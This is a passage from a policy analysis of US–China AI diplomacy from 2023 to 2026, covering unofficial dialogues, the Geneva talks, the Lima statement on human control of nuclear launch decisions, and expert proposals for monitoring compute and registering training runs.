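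Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Chinese and Western groups had held a dozen such discussions since 2023. This later figure is hard to compare, but if it counts individual meetings, it seems low, because the Brookings–Tsinghua teams alone met at least four times between February 2024 and February 2025.

### Compute in the unofficial talks

The public accounts of these dialogues contain no proposal to exchange compute data and no evidence that anyone exchanged it. The private memos from the early Brookings–Tsinghua rounds and the discussions in Geneva remain unpublished, so outsiders cannot rule out that the participants talked about computing clusters. A secret exchange of official figures is much less likely, because academics and former officials would not normally have had such figures, and a serving official who had them would have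 had little reason to share them at an unofficial meeting.

The participants also disagreed about the prospects for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human thinking across the board. Those prospects affect how much a chip count matters. At the 2025 event, Lu doubted that the current technical path would lead to AGI. He said present systems still depended on big data and on what the automated transcript gives as "the scouting lore". He presumably meant the scaling law, the observation that models improve fairly predictably with more compute and data. Dong said many Chinese experts doubted that large language models were the only route to AGI. Xiao added that others in China strongly believed AGI was coming.

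People who think scaling will stall have little reason to use a rival's clusters to predict dangerous AI, but those who expect it to continue have a strong reason to want to know how much computing power the rival has, and perhaps an equally strong reason to hide how much they have themselves.

Chips come up in unofficial talks about trade and industry. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists semiconductors among the subjects that former officials and experts discussed in Beijing in October 2025. The dialogue had reached its eighth round, so experts from both countries were evidently willing to talk about chips, at least as an economic matter.

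### The agreement at Woodside

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. Days earlier, the South China Morning Post had reported that they were ready to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads, but they announced no such ban. Biden told reporters afterwards that the two countries would get their experts together to discuss AI "risk and safety issues", and did not elaborate. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the result a "modest deliverable".

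The participant in the Thailand talks who spoke anonymously to DefenseScoop gave Track II much of the credit. This person said AI probably would not have been among the summit's seven agreed items if unofficial talks had not made officials on both sides comfortable recommending it to their leaders. That is plausible, though it comes from an interested party and neither government's summary of the meeting mentions unofficial talks. AI was also a hard topic to avoid by then. Biden said almost every major leader he met wanted to discuss it, and China had joined the British AI summit and signed its declaration two weeks before the meeting.

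The two readouts describe the agreement differently. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, in which the leaders affirm the need to address the risks of advanced systems and improve safety through government talks. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) mentions AI four times, always as a field for dialogue or cooperation and never alongside the words "risk" or "safety". American officials could have left Woodside expecting a meeting about dangerous models, while Chinese officials expected one about working together on technology.

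Neither government mentioned compute data, and the readouts gave no date or agenda for the AI talks. The presidents did argue about access to technology. Xi said that American export controls seriously hurt China's legitimate interests and asked for an end to unilateral sanctions, while Biden said he would keep preventing advanced American technology from being used against US security. The White House also said that working-level consultations on export control enforcement would continue. Any American request for China's chip totals would have come from a government that was trying to limit those totals, and Chinese officials could reasonably have taken it as a request for help with enforcement.

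## The Geneva talks of May 2024

American and Chinese officials took six months to arrange the AI talks agreed at Woodside. In January 2024 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, met the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, in Bangkok. Sullivan said afterwards that the dialogue could start within a few months, according to the South China Morning Post's *China-US talks in Bangkok yield ‘useful’ discussions on Taiwan, other issues*. The two sides also spoke several times about the agenda. On 14 May about nine officials from each country met for seven hours at a Geneva hotel, The Japan Times (2024) reported. They announced no agreement, and no second round took place while Biden was in office.

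### What each side wanted beforehand

American officials told reporters that they wanted an exchange of views, mainly about the most advanced AI systems. The two governments would compare what they meant by "risk" and "safety", explain their domestic rules and discuss international governance. *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’* (Han, 2024) reported that the Americans expected no joint statement and had ruled out technical collaboration and joint work on frontier research. One official said that policies to protect American technology were "not up for negotiation", though Washington was open to a channel for discussing them.

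Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* also reports that an American official accused China of rapidly deploying AI in civilian, military and national security work, often in ways that harmed the security of the United States and its allies. The same official compared the talks to Cold War efforts to avoid nuclear war with the Soviet Union, and expected them to lay the groundwork for later rounds. Another official told Han that the United States had a more self-interested reason for going, because other countries would take American views on AI safety more seriously if they saw Washington engaging with China.

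China's aims are harder to document because much of the evidence from before the meeting comes from outside observers. The Institute for China-America Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in April that Beijing would prefer to talk about developing AI cooperatively, while Washington mainly wanted to manage high-risk frontier models. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Han that China hoped to gain insight and influence from international discussions of AI, and to look like a responsible power.

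### The delegations

Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American delegation of officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Chhabra was the senior director for technology and national security at the White House's National Security Council, and Center was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology.

Yang Tao, who ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, was the Chinese co-chair. Besides the Foreign Ministry, the Chinese delegation represented five bodies:

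- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the National Development and Reform Commission, which is the state planning agency
- the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the Communist Party's Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission

With about nine seats for six bodies, several of them probably sent one person each.

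Geopolitechs, a newsletter whose author had taken part in expert discussions of AI governance, wrote that the choice of Yang suggested Beijing saw the meeting mainly as US–China diplomacy and only secondarily as a discussion of AI safety. Yang came from the department that manages relations with the United States. China could instead have sent its arms control department, which handles international negotiations on AI.

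*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) says that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. The list of agencies only partly supports this, because China's science and industry ministries also took part and the two American chairs held national security and diplomatic posts. Neither government published the names of the other participants, so outsiders can't tell how many on either side understood how developers train and test frontier models.

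Neither country's defense ministry appears on the lists. The chairs were also fairly junior for talks that the press called "high-level", and RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) described the participants as mid-level officials. They could explain their governments' chip policies, but presumably could not change them in Geneva.

### The two readouts

Each government published its own readout the next day. Adrienne Watson, spokesperson for the National Security Council, issued the American one, which the American Presidency Project has archived as *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). Yang's department posted the Chinese one on WeChat, and Geopolitechs reproduced it with a translation. CGTN published an official English version, *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

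| | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the event | Talks on AI risk and safety | First meeting of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
| Leaders | Chhabra and Center; no Chinese official named | Yang, Center and Chhabra as co-chairs |
| Tone | Candid and constructive | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Subjects | Each side's approach to AI safety and managing risk | Each side's view of the risks, its rules, and its measures to promote development through AI |
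| Benefits of AI | Sustainable development for rich and poor countries | AI that puts people first and is beneficial, safe and fair |
| International governance | Global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | The United Nations as main channel; a global framework and standards |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (China) | American restrictions and pressure on China in AI |
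| Joint conclusions | None | AI brings opportunities and risks; both sides will carry out what the presidents agreed |
| Future contact | The United States wants to keep lines of communication open | China is willing to communicate and coordinate more with other countries, including the United States |

Only the Chinese readout contains joint conclusions. Watson attributed each position to the United States alone, including the wish to keep talking. Even by China's account, the two sides agreed on little beyond the already widely accepted view that AI brings both opportunities and risks.

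Some English versions of the Chinese text make the meeting sound more harmonious than it was. Geopolitechs and Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) both say the two sides discussed other issues of "mutual concern". The Chinese phrase, *gezi guanqie*, refers to each side's own concerns, which may have differed. CGTN's translation, "other issues of concern", is closer.

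The American complaint about misuse is vague. AP's *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (2024), which SecurityWeek also carried, noted that Watson did not specify what kind of misuse she meant or who else was responsible. Geopolitechs guessed at surveillance, disinformation and human rights, which American officials often raise with China. The briefing before the talks points more towards military and security uses. Watson may well have chosen a word broad enough to cover all of these.

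The two governments also disagreed about where to make international rules. China wanted the United Nations to take the lead, partly to stop American companies and the American government from dominating, according to *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (China-US Focus, 2024). The United States did work through the UN when that served its interests. That March, it led a General Assembly resolution on AI that China and more than 120 other countries co-sponsored. But Watson wrote only of "global consensus" and did not mention the UN, rules or standards.

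### Compute as a grievance

Neither readout mentions compute or chips by name, but China protested against *xianzhi daya*, which Geopolitechs translates as "restrictions and pressure" and CGTN as "restrictions and repression". RSIS took this as a clear reference to the Commerce Department's export controls, which had restricted sales of the most powerful American AI chips to China since October 2022.

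Participants later described a bigger clash than the readouts suggest. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). A month after the meeting, China-US Focus likewise reported that the Chinese wanted to reverse the limits on technology. The Chinese side also proposed joint AI research, which the Americans had publicly ruled out before leaving for Geneva.

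The Chinese reaction did not necessarily reflect indifference to safety. Some Chinese experts believed that their country was already ahead of the United States in regulating AI, Geopolitechs reported. Chinese companies had to label AI-generated content, use lawful training data and pass safety evaluations, while the United States relied on voluntary promises by companies and an executive order that might not survive the next election. China was also unlikely to welcome a lecture on extreme risks from a government that was cutting off its supply of chips. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

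Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China was as ignorant of the risks, or as uninterested in AGI, as it claimed. The newspaper noted that Beijing often gets a better deal by presenting itself as the side that is behind, and a delegation that wanted more chips had an obvious reason to treat the dangers of the strongest models as someone else's problem.

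Singer writes that a possible "chips for safety" bargain, in which the United States would relax its controls in return for stronger Chinese safety measures, was rejected in 2024. Neither readout records such an offer, so it is unclear whether China formally made one. The deal would have traded chips for promises, but it might also have produced some compute data, because a government that releases sensitive goods on conditions usually wants to know where they end up.

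Some of the agencies at the talks could have discussed compute data seriously. The US Commerce Department ran the export controls, while China's planning commission and industry ministry deal with data centers and the chip industry. The dispute over export controls explains their attendance better than preparation for a technical discussion of hardware does. China was going to protest about the controls, so the United States needed someone who could defend them, and China had reason to bring the ministries whose industries were suffering. No published account mentions anyone bringing or requesting figures on computing clusters.

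China's complaint also gave it a reason not to share such figures. A high chip total would have suggested that chips were getting past the controls, and a low one that the controls were working. Neither would have helped Yang argue for lifting them. This is an inference from the two sides' positions, as no participant has publicly explained why compute data did not come up.

American officials may not have been thinking about chip counts either. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Sullivan argues that verification is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons because algorithms are harder to count than missiles. He does not consider counting chips, which would be much easier. The article appeared well after the talks, so it is only weak evidence of what the White House was considering in 2024.

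The Geneva talks therefore reached the first step on the disclosure scale, an exchange of views, but not the second. The Americans had wanted to compare definitions of risk and safety, and the two sides may have done so, but they announced no shared terms. Even the Brookings and Tsinghua experts kept separate definitions.

### Poor preparation or a realistic aim

Ryan Hass of Brookings made the harshest public criticism of the meeting. On a Brookings podcast in July 2026, he called it "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda and of what they would achieve. He argued that diplomats should agree on both before any new talks.

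Hass was out of government in 2024, but people who attended the talks support much of his criticism. They told the Los Angeles Times that the American delegation arrived with high hopes, which the Chinese abruptly dashed. This seems at odds with the public briefings, in which American officials had promised nothing. Perhaps the Americans had low hopes of an agreement but still expected a serious conversation about dangerous models.

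"Unprepared" may be too strong, though. The two governments had discussed the agenda several times, and a think tank had described their conflicting priorities a month in advance. Xi had complained about export controls directly to Biden at Woodside. American officials are unlikely to have been surprised that Yang raised them again, even if they were disappointed by how quickly he did so.

More preparation would have helped only if one side had given way on the agenda. China could have agreed to leave out export controls, or the United States could have agreed to discuss them properly, perhaps in a separate session. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, favours keeping the dispute in the economic channels where the two governments already discuss it. Kimmel complains that past efforts at dialogue turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or were derailed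 by unrelated disputes. A separate channel might have made the Geneva talks calmer, but only if Chinese officials had believed they could gain something from it.

Other observers thought that the meeting itself was about as much as anyone could have hoped for. Geopolitechs called it a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue" and considered even that a success, given how tense relations were. RSIS valued the precedent. Sullivan concedes that the meeting produced no significant results but considers it an important step, and he writes that the two sides identified critical areas of risk for further work. He is defending his own policy, and neither readout lists any such areas.

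Even if opening a channel was the only realistic aim, Geneva arguably fell short, because a channel has to stay open to be useful. In an AP report carried by SecurityWeek at the time, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, said the talks' success would depend on whether they continued. The two governments did not hold another round for two years.

AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, views the meeting more favorably and credits it with producing the presidents' statement on nuclear weapons that November. This is doubtful, because Sullivan writes that the statement took more than a year to negotiate, which would mean that work on it began before the Geneva talks, though the meeting may have helped it along.

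### Why no second round followed

Both governments had expected more than one meeting. American officials spoke of future rounds, and China called Geneva the "first meeting" of a dialogue. In June, Nathaniel Fick, the American ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said the United States wanted to continue. According to China-US Focus, he suggested that the two countries could exchange information on how they align frontier AI systems with human values.

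Sullivan and Wang Yi met again near Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024. They agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024). On AI, the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) mentions only a discussion of "next steps" on safety and risk. It also mentions plans for a call between the two presidents in the coming weeks and another between military commanders in the near future, so the White House was willing to announce contacts it expected soon.

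The dispute over technology had not changed. Wang urged the United States to stop suppressing China in science and technology, and Sullivan said the United States would keep preventing others from using its advanced technology against its security. A second meeting on the same terms would probably have gone much like the first, so neither side had a strong reason to hurry.

Officials had taken 181 days to get from Woodside to Geneva. If they had needed as long after the August meeting, the second round would have fallen on 25 February 2025, five weeks after Biden left office. They could have moved faster, since a second meeting should need less preparation than a first, but the American election in November gave China a good reason to wait. Before the vote, Beijing would have been discussing American safety policies that the next president might abandon, and RSIS had warned in May that a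 new Trump administration might suspend the talks altogether.

Sullivan puts more weight on a difference in urgency. He believes that Xi and Wang were sincere in authorising the talks but saw them as a long-term process and felt far less pressure to move quickly than the Americans did. That fits the phrase "at an appropriate time", but it is harder to square with China announcing a second round when the White House did not. However, the promise had no date, so it committed China to little, and China may have wanted credit for its willingness to talk.

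The nuclear statement may also have taken up some of the diplomats' time. Kimmel says the two governments launched a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024, and recommends starting the new dialogue the same way, with one or two narrow subjects. Officials already struggling to agree on one sentence about nuclear weapons may have seen little point in another seven hours of talks on AI in general.

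There is no public record of either government refusing to meet. The most likely explanation is that the dispute over chips made a second round look unrewarding, and the approaching US election then let both sides put it off. During the transition, Sullivan urged Trump's incoming team to pick up the dialogue, but he said they "didn't seem particularly interested in it".

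## The nuclear statement of November 2024

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi held their last meeting before Biden left office, at Xi's hotel in Lima, Peru. Both governments announced afterwards that the leaders saw a need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan told reporters that day that the two countries had never made this statement before (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The statement is a declared principle, the third step on the disclosure scale, so it goes further than anything from the Geneva talks.

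### Two readouts and a longer Chinese account

The White House readout has three sentences on what the leaders agreed about AI. They affirmed the need to address AI's risks, improve its safety and spread its benefits. They affirmed human control over nuclear decisions. They stressed that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. All three sentences attribute the view to both leaders, whereas the American readout from Geneva gave only the US position.

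Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints China's main readout beside the American one. The Chinese readout has the same nuclear sentence, with "stressed" instead of "affirmed". It leaves out the sentence on military AI and does not mention AI's risks or safety, which China's account of AI at Woodside also omitted. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson added the points on military AI and AI risk the next day, and the ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) lists them among the meeting's "common understandings". China therefore accepted all three American sentences but put only one in its most prominent text.

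In the Chinese version from the state news agency Xinhua, the nuclear phrase ends a long sentence about AI governance. Its grammar is slightly ambiguous. It can mean that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, as in the official English, or that the two countries should keep to a decision that humans control the weapons. The second reading would make the phrase sound even more like existing policy.

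Neither readout mentions AI in the phrase about nuclear weapons, so its meaning depends on the surrounding sentences. Xinhua's short English report, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), made that meaning explicit by adding the words "instead of AI".

The presidents signed nothing. Sullivan called the result an agreement, but Pranay Vaddi, a former White House senior director for arms control, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, "I wouldn't call it an agreement." He still thought that getting one sentence into two readouts counted as a win in arms control diplomacy with China. The statement has no expiry date or withdrawal clause, and it set up no body, like the US–Soviet commission, where either side could raise a complaint.

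Sullivan also admitted that he had no assurance from Donald Trump's incoming team that it would honour the statement. American policy has nonetheless continued under Trump. Vaddi said in 2026 that the Pentagon had reaffirmed the need for a human in any decision to use nuclear weapons, and that Congress had written a similar requirement into a defence law.

### What "the decision to use" leaves out

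Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* lists five functions of a nuclear command system: managing the forces, planning their use, monitoring the situation, making decisions, and directing the forces afterwards. The Lima statement covers only one part of decision-making, the final choice of whether to order a launch, which comes at the end of a long process.

The United States had already made a broader commitment on its own. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's main public document on nuclear policy, requires human involvement in every step essential to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The Lima statement includes neither "informing", which would cover warnings and advice, nor "executing", which would cover what happens after the order.

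Suppose an AI system misreads satellite data and reports a missile attack. Another system recommends a retaliatory strike, and the president, with a few minutes to decide, approves it. A human has made the decision, so nobody has broken the Lima principle. Under the 2022 wording, someone could at least ask which human had checked the warning. War on the Rocks similarly argues that keeping AI from taking control of the weapons does little to reduce the real risks of an unintended launch.

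The statement is also vague about what happens after the order. Vaddi imagined a future president who approves "option 1A" and leaves autonomous weapons already in the region to strike the targets. He said no American nuclear delivery system works this way today. If one did, lawyers could argue about whether the president's one decision to use nuclear weapons covered every strike or each strike needed its own.

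The sentence on nuclear weapons does not cover conventional weapons, even those that could destroy nuclear forces. Vaddi gave the example of a weapon that waits in the air for a mobile missile launcher to appear. An attack on launchers could easily make their owner fear for the rest of its arsenal. The sentence on prudent military AI would apply to such a weapon but does not forbid it.

Both countries had reasons to keep the statement narrow. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, said on the same podcast that AI would be hugely useful for early warning and that people who summarise the principle as "no AI" in nuclear command are badly wrong. Tsinghua CISS likewise considers a complete ban unrealistic and wants the two sides to look for red lines both can accept.

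Neither government can check whether the other is keeping its word, because that would require knowing how the other's military uses AI, which Vaddi called a well-kept secret. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes that military officials in nuclear-armed states report regularly on the AI tools in their nuclear operations and that independent auditors examine them, but the Lima statement provides for neither measure.

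### Did unofficial talks produce it?

Brookings, which runs the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, has claimed much of the credit. According to its *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, five years of discussions in the dialogue laid the groundwork for the presidents' decision. Colin Kahl, the head of the American team, was more careful at the Brookings event in January 2025. He said that the experts had found they agreed on human control of nuclear launches and that the presidents had then "endorsed this principle". Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps fund the dialogue, went further and traced the result to the joint work on a glossary.

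The experts reached the principle before the presidents did. They had also discussed AI and nuclear weapons early on; Jacquelyn Schneider recalled that her first attempt at scenarios for the group included nuclear use. But the glossary can't have started the negotiations, because the American team published its version only 78 days before the Lima meeting, and by Sullivan's account the governments had been negotiating for most of a year by then.

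The American government also had its own sources for the idea. In 2021, a national commission on AI recommended limits on AI in nuclear launch decisions, and McGuire proposed a government statement. He remembered Pentagon officials finding the proposal odd because they couldn't see why anyone would hand such decisions to a machine. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review included the statement, and Britain and France made similar commitments that year.

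Kahl was the Pentagon's policy chief when the review came out, so it is hard to say who influenced whom. An idea he later discussed with the Chinese experts may have come to the dialogue from the American government.

Washington then spent two years trying to get other countries to sign up. In February 2023 it put the human-control commitment into a draft political declaration on military AI. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* reports that it removed the commitment from the November version after consultations had shown that it might stop some countries from joining. Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* reported that in June 2023 Sullivan publicly named keeping a human in the loop as a possible arms control measure. The administration hoped for progress with China at Woodside that autumn but did not get formal talks on the subject, though Sullivan and Foreign Minister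 Wang Yi were to keep discussing it.

American officials tried again in public on 2 May 2024, when Paul Dean of the State Department invited China and Russia to match the American, British and French commitments. China showed little interest in nuclear diplomacy that spring. Liang and Kuramitsu (2024), in *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*, reported that Beijing had given no substantive answer to American proposals on launch notifications, a crisis hotline and avoiding clashes in space. At the Lima briefing, a reporter reminded Sullivan that weeks or months earlier China had refused to sign a document from a meeting in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches. Sullivan did not dispute this. When asked how China's position had changed, he said only that the two sides did not have the agreement when they met at Woodside and now they did.

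China may not have objected to the principle itself. Its UN ambassador had said in March 2024 that weapon systems using AI should stay under human control at all times. An analyst in GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* thought Beijing agreed with Washington but might hold back because the United States refused to promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Lawfare suggested that Chinese officials may have distrusted the proposal because it was American, and that they gained nothing from a promise the United States had already made to everyone. Sullivan says Russia had opposed similar language, so a separate deal with Washington would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow.

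The earlier American, British and French commitments covered actions that inform and execute a decision on using nuclear weapons. The sentence China accepted in November 2024 omitted those words. Beijing may have changed its position less than it seemed to, and the Americans may have settled for a shorter promise, but no negotiator has publicly described the drafts.

The public record shows that the United States held its position before the talks with China, that officials pursued it directly for about a year, and that unofficial experts had agreed on the same point. It does not show what persuaded Xi. The dialogue could have helped by making the idea familiar to retired Chinese officers with friends still in service, or by giving American officials a reason to ask again. It could also have made no difference. Unofficial talks are meant to be deniable, so the dialogue's absence from both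 readouts proves little either way. Nobody has published a Chinese memo citing the dialogue, which would be much better evidence than the order of events.

Sullivan ran the official channel and, unsurprisingly, favours it in his own account. He calls unofficial talks valuable but no substitute for direct engagement between governments, and he does not credit them with the Lima statement.

### Why a promise is easier than a declaration

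The Lima statement is a poor model for sharing compute data because it deals with risk reduction, while a compute declaration resembles arms control by Sullivan's definition. Asked by a reporter whether further nuclear work would mean arms control, Sullivan said that arms control is about "how many weapons do you have and where they deploy", while risk reduction is about avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. A compute declaration would list how many chips a country has and where they are. China has continued to resist that kind of openness. Eighteen months after Lima, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) reported that Beijing had ruled out discussing the growth of its nuclear arsenal.

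The Lima statement does not seem to have required either military to change anything. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, had noted that both countries' nuclear command systems still required human decisions. *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) reports that an American security memo had ruled out, the month before the summit, using AI to bypass launch procedures. Sullivan said there was no imminent risk of anyone handing control to AI.

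He has been less consistent about how easy the promise was. In January 2026 he wrote that nothing is "low-hanging fruit" with the Chinese government, but in a PBS interview he called the Lima statement "relatively low-hanging fruit". Both descriptions are fair in a way, because the promise was easy to keep but took about a year to negotiate. If a promise that changed nothing took that long, one that required sharing sensitive figures would probably take longer, unless something frightened both governments into hurrying.

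*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) identifies another difference. Neither country's restraint depended on the other's, and the governments negotiated only when and where to announce it. An American president would want to keep control of US nuclear weapons even if China handed control of its own to a computer. With compute data, each government would most like to receive the other's figures and keep its own secret.

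Suppose a government gains *b* from learning its rival's figures and loses *c* by revealing its own. If both governments declare, each gets *b* − *c*. If only one declares, the silent one gets *b*, which is better whenever *c* is above zero. A government will therefore declare only if staying silent would mean losing the other's data, or some other benefit, and if it believes that the data are true. At Lima *c* was close to zero, so neither side needed this kind of bargain.

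The exchange would also be uneven. China can already learn a good deal about who owns American AI chips from public sources, so its *b* is fairly small, but its *c* could be large. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms. He says Chinese companies make up some of the shortage by buying American chips through gaps in the export controls, renting them abroad or smuggling them.

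The Lima statement gave American officials no information comparable to a declaration of China's chip stock. If China declared chips equal to one million H100s, for example, and they knew that legal imports accounted for 500,000 and Chinese factories for another 300,000, they could infer that about 200,000 had arrived illegally.

McGuire doubts that the statement is a good model even for other limits on military AI. He calls nuclear weapons "likely a class of one", because he can think of no other military capability where both governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI. His argument applies less directly to declaring compute, which would not require either country to give up any capability. But it does suggest that the two governments had to narrow the subject a great deal before they could agree on a statement.

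### Whether the first principle makes the next step easier

Sullivan presented the Lima statement as a first step. "You need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there," he told reporters, and he later described the statement to the Los Angeles Times as "a breaking of the seal". On this view, reaching any agreement on AI mattered more than what it said. Officials had learned whom to call and which words Beijing would accept, and their successors could start from agreed wording.

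Cold War history gives this argument some support. The first SALT agreement, in 1972, included no official Soviet count of weapons, and the Soviet Union supplied one for the second treaty seven years later. But the 1972 agreement was binding and both sides could check it by satellite, so they gained years of practice in dealing with suspected violations. The Lima statement offers no such practice. McGuire draws a different lesson, arguing that nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow achieved nothing substantial until the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened both governments, and that the hotline and a partial test ban followed in 1963.

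Experts have suggested several ways to build on the Lima statement. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommends an official dialogue on military AI. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua suggests extending the principle to other nuclear powers, according to AI Safety in China's *China, US launch AI dialogue*. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the possibility of agreements on human involvement in early warning, which would fill one of the biggest gaps in the Lima wording. None of these ideas requires either country to reveal how many chips it has.

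Proposals like these show that experts find the statement a useful starting point. Evidence that it made a more demanding step easier could come from a later agreement that called for something the governments were not already doing, such as explaining to each other how humans check an AI-generated missile warning. That evidence would be stronger if the agreement repeated the Lima language, or if the negotiators said that the earlier success had won over sceptics at home. If the agreement came straight after a scare, however, the scare might explain it just as well.

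So far the evidence is thin. The governments held no further official AI talks until 2026, and the Los Angeles Times attributed the renewed interest that spring to alarm over Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic with powerful hacking abilities. An understanding on military decisions followed later that year. It could be the second step that Sullivan had in mind, but it involved no compute data. China had already conceded more in September 2024, two months before it endorsed the nuclear principle in Lima, when it gave the United States advance notice of a missile test and so shared real information about its nuclear forces.

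## What unofficial groups wrote about compute, 2023 to 2026

A month before Presidents Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to start official AI talks, Chinese and Western scientists recommended that governments monitor large data centers. They met from 18 to 20 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The conveners were Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. IDAIS has since been held in Beijing and Venice (2024), Shanghai (2025) and London (2026), and each meeting has produced a signed statement.

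In *International AI safety dialogues*, the think tank IAPS describes this type of meeting as similar to Track II diplomacy and says most participants have a technical background in AI. They probably know more about training runs and clusters than the security experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.

### The Chinese signatories

The table shows the number of names listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, grouped by where people worked, not by nationality.

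| Statement | Signatories | From China |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | 19 | 4 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | 13 |
| Venice, September 2024 | 31 | 11 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | 15 |

The four in 2023 were Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and HongJiang Zhang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. More than 20 experts attended that meeting, but only some of them signed, according to Tsinghua AIR, the institute Ya-Qin Zhang runs.

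Company people joined in Beijing, where the chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance both signed. ByteDance had stayed away from the private Geneva talks a few months earlier. Both signatories presumably knew, or could easily find out, how many chips their companies had. Zhipu's chief scientist signed in Venice, and a co-founder of another developer, StepFun, signed in Shanghai.

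No signatory is listed with a post in a Chinese ministry or the Chinese military. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, each time with no post listed. The Shanghai signatories closest to government were two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes as important in testing AI, advising on policy and setting standards. The signatures show what well-connected Chinese experts were willing to endorse publicly, but they did not commit the Chinese government or the experts' employers to anything.

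### Data centers and training runs in the first two statements

The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) prints the Ditchley Park statement in English and Chinese. The statement's only sentence about hardware begins, "Governments should monitor large-scale data centers and track AI incidents". The signatories did not define "large-scale" or list what a government should find out about a data center.

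They also recommended requiring anyone who creates, sells or uses a model above a certain capability level to register it, including open-source copies. The English paragraph opens with "In domestic regulation", which most naturally means that each government would watch the data centers and models in its own country. The Chinese version uses *zai zhengfu jianguan zhong*, "in government regulation", and has no word for "domestic". A Chinese reader would probably still picture a government regulating its own companies, but the limit is less explicit.

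Compute thresholds first appeared in the second statement, which IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces. The signatories in Beijing called for immediate "domestic registration for AI models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds". ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) says both statements reflect expert consensus on compute thresholds, but the Ditchley Park text has only a capability threshold.

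The difference affects when a government hears about a model. A developer can't be sure how capable a model is until it has trained and tested it, whereas it can work out the compute in advance. Suppose that the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, a figure chosen only for illustration. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, so it would cross the threshold after

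10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 29 days

A company that had booked the cluster for 90 days would know before it started that it had to register, whereas under a capability threshold alone it might not learn this until the 90 days were over.

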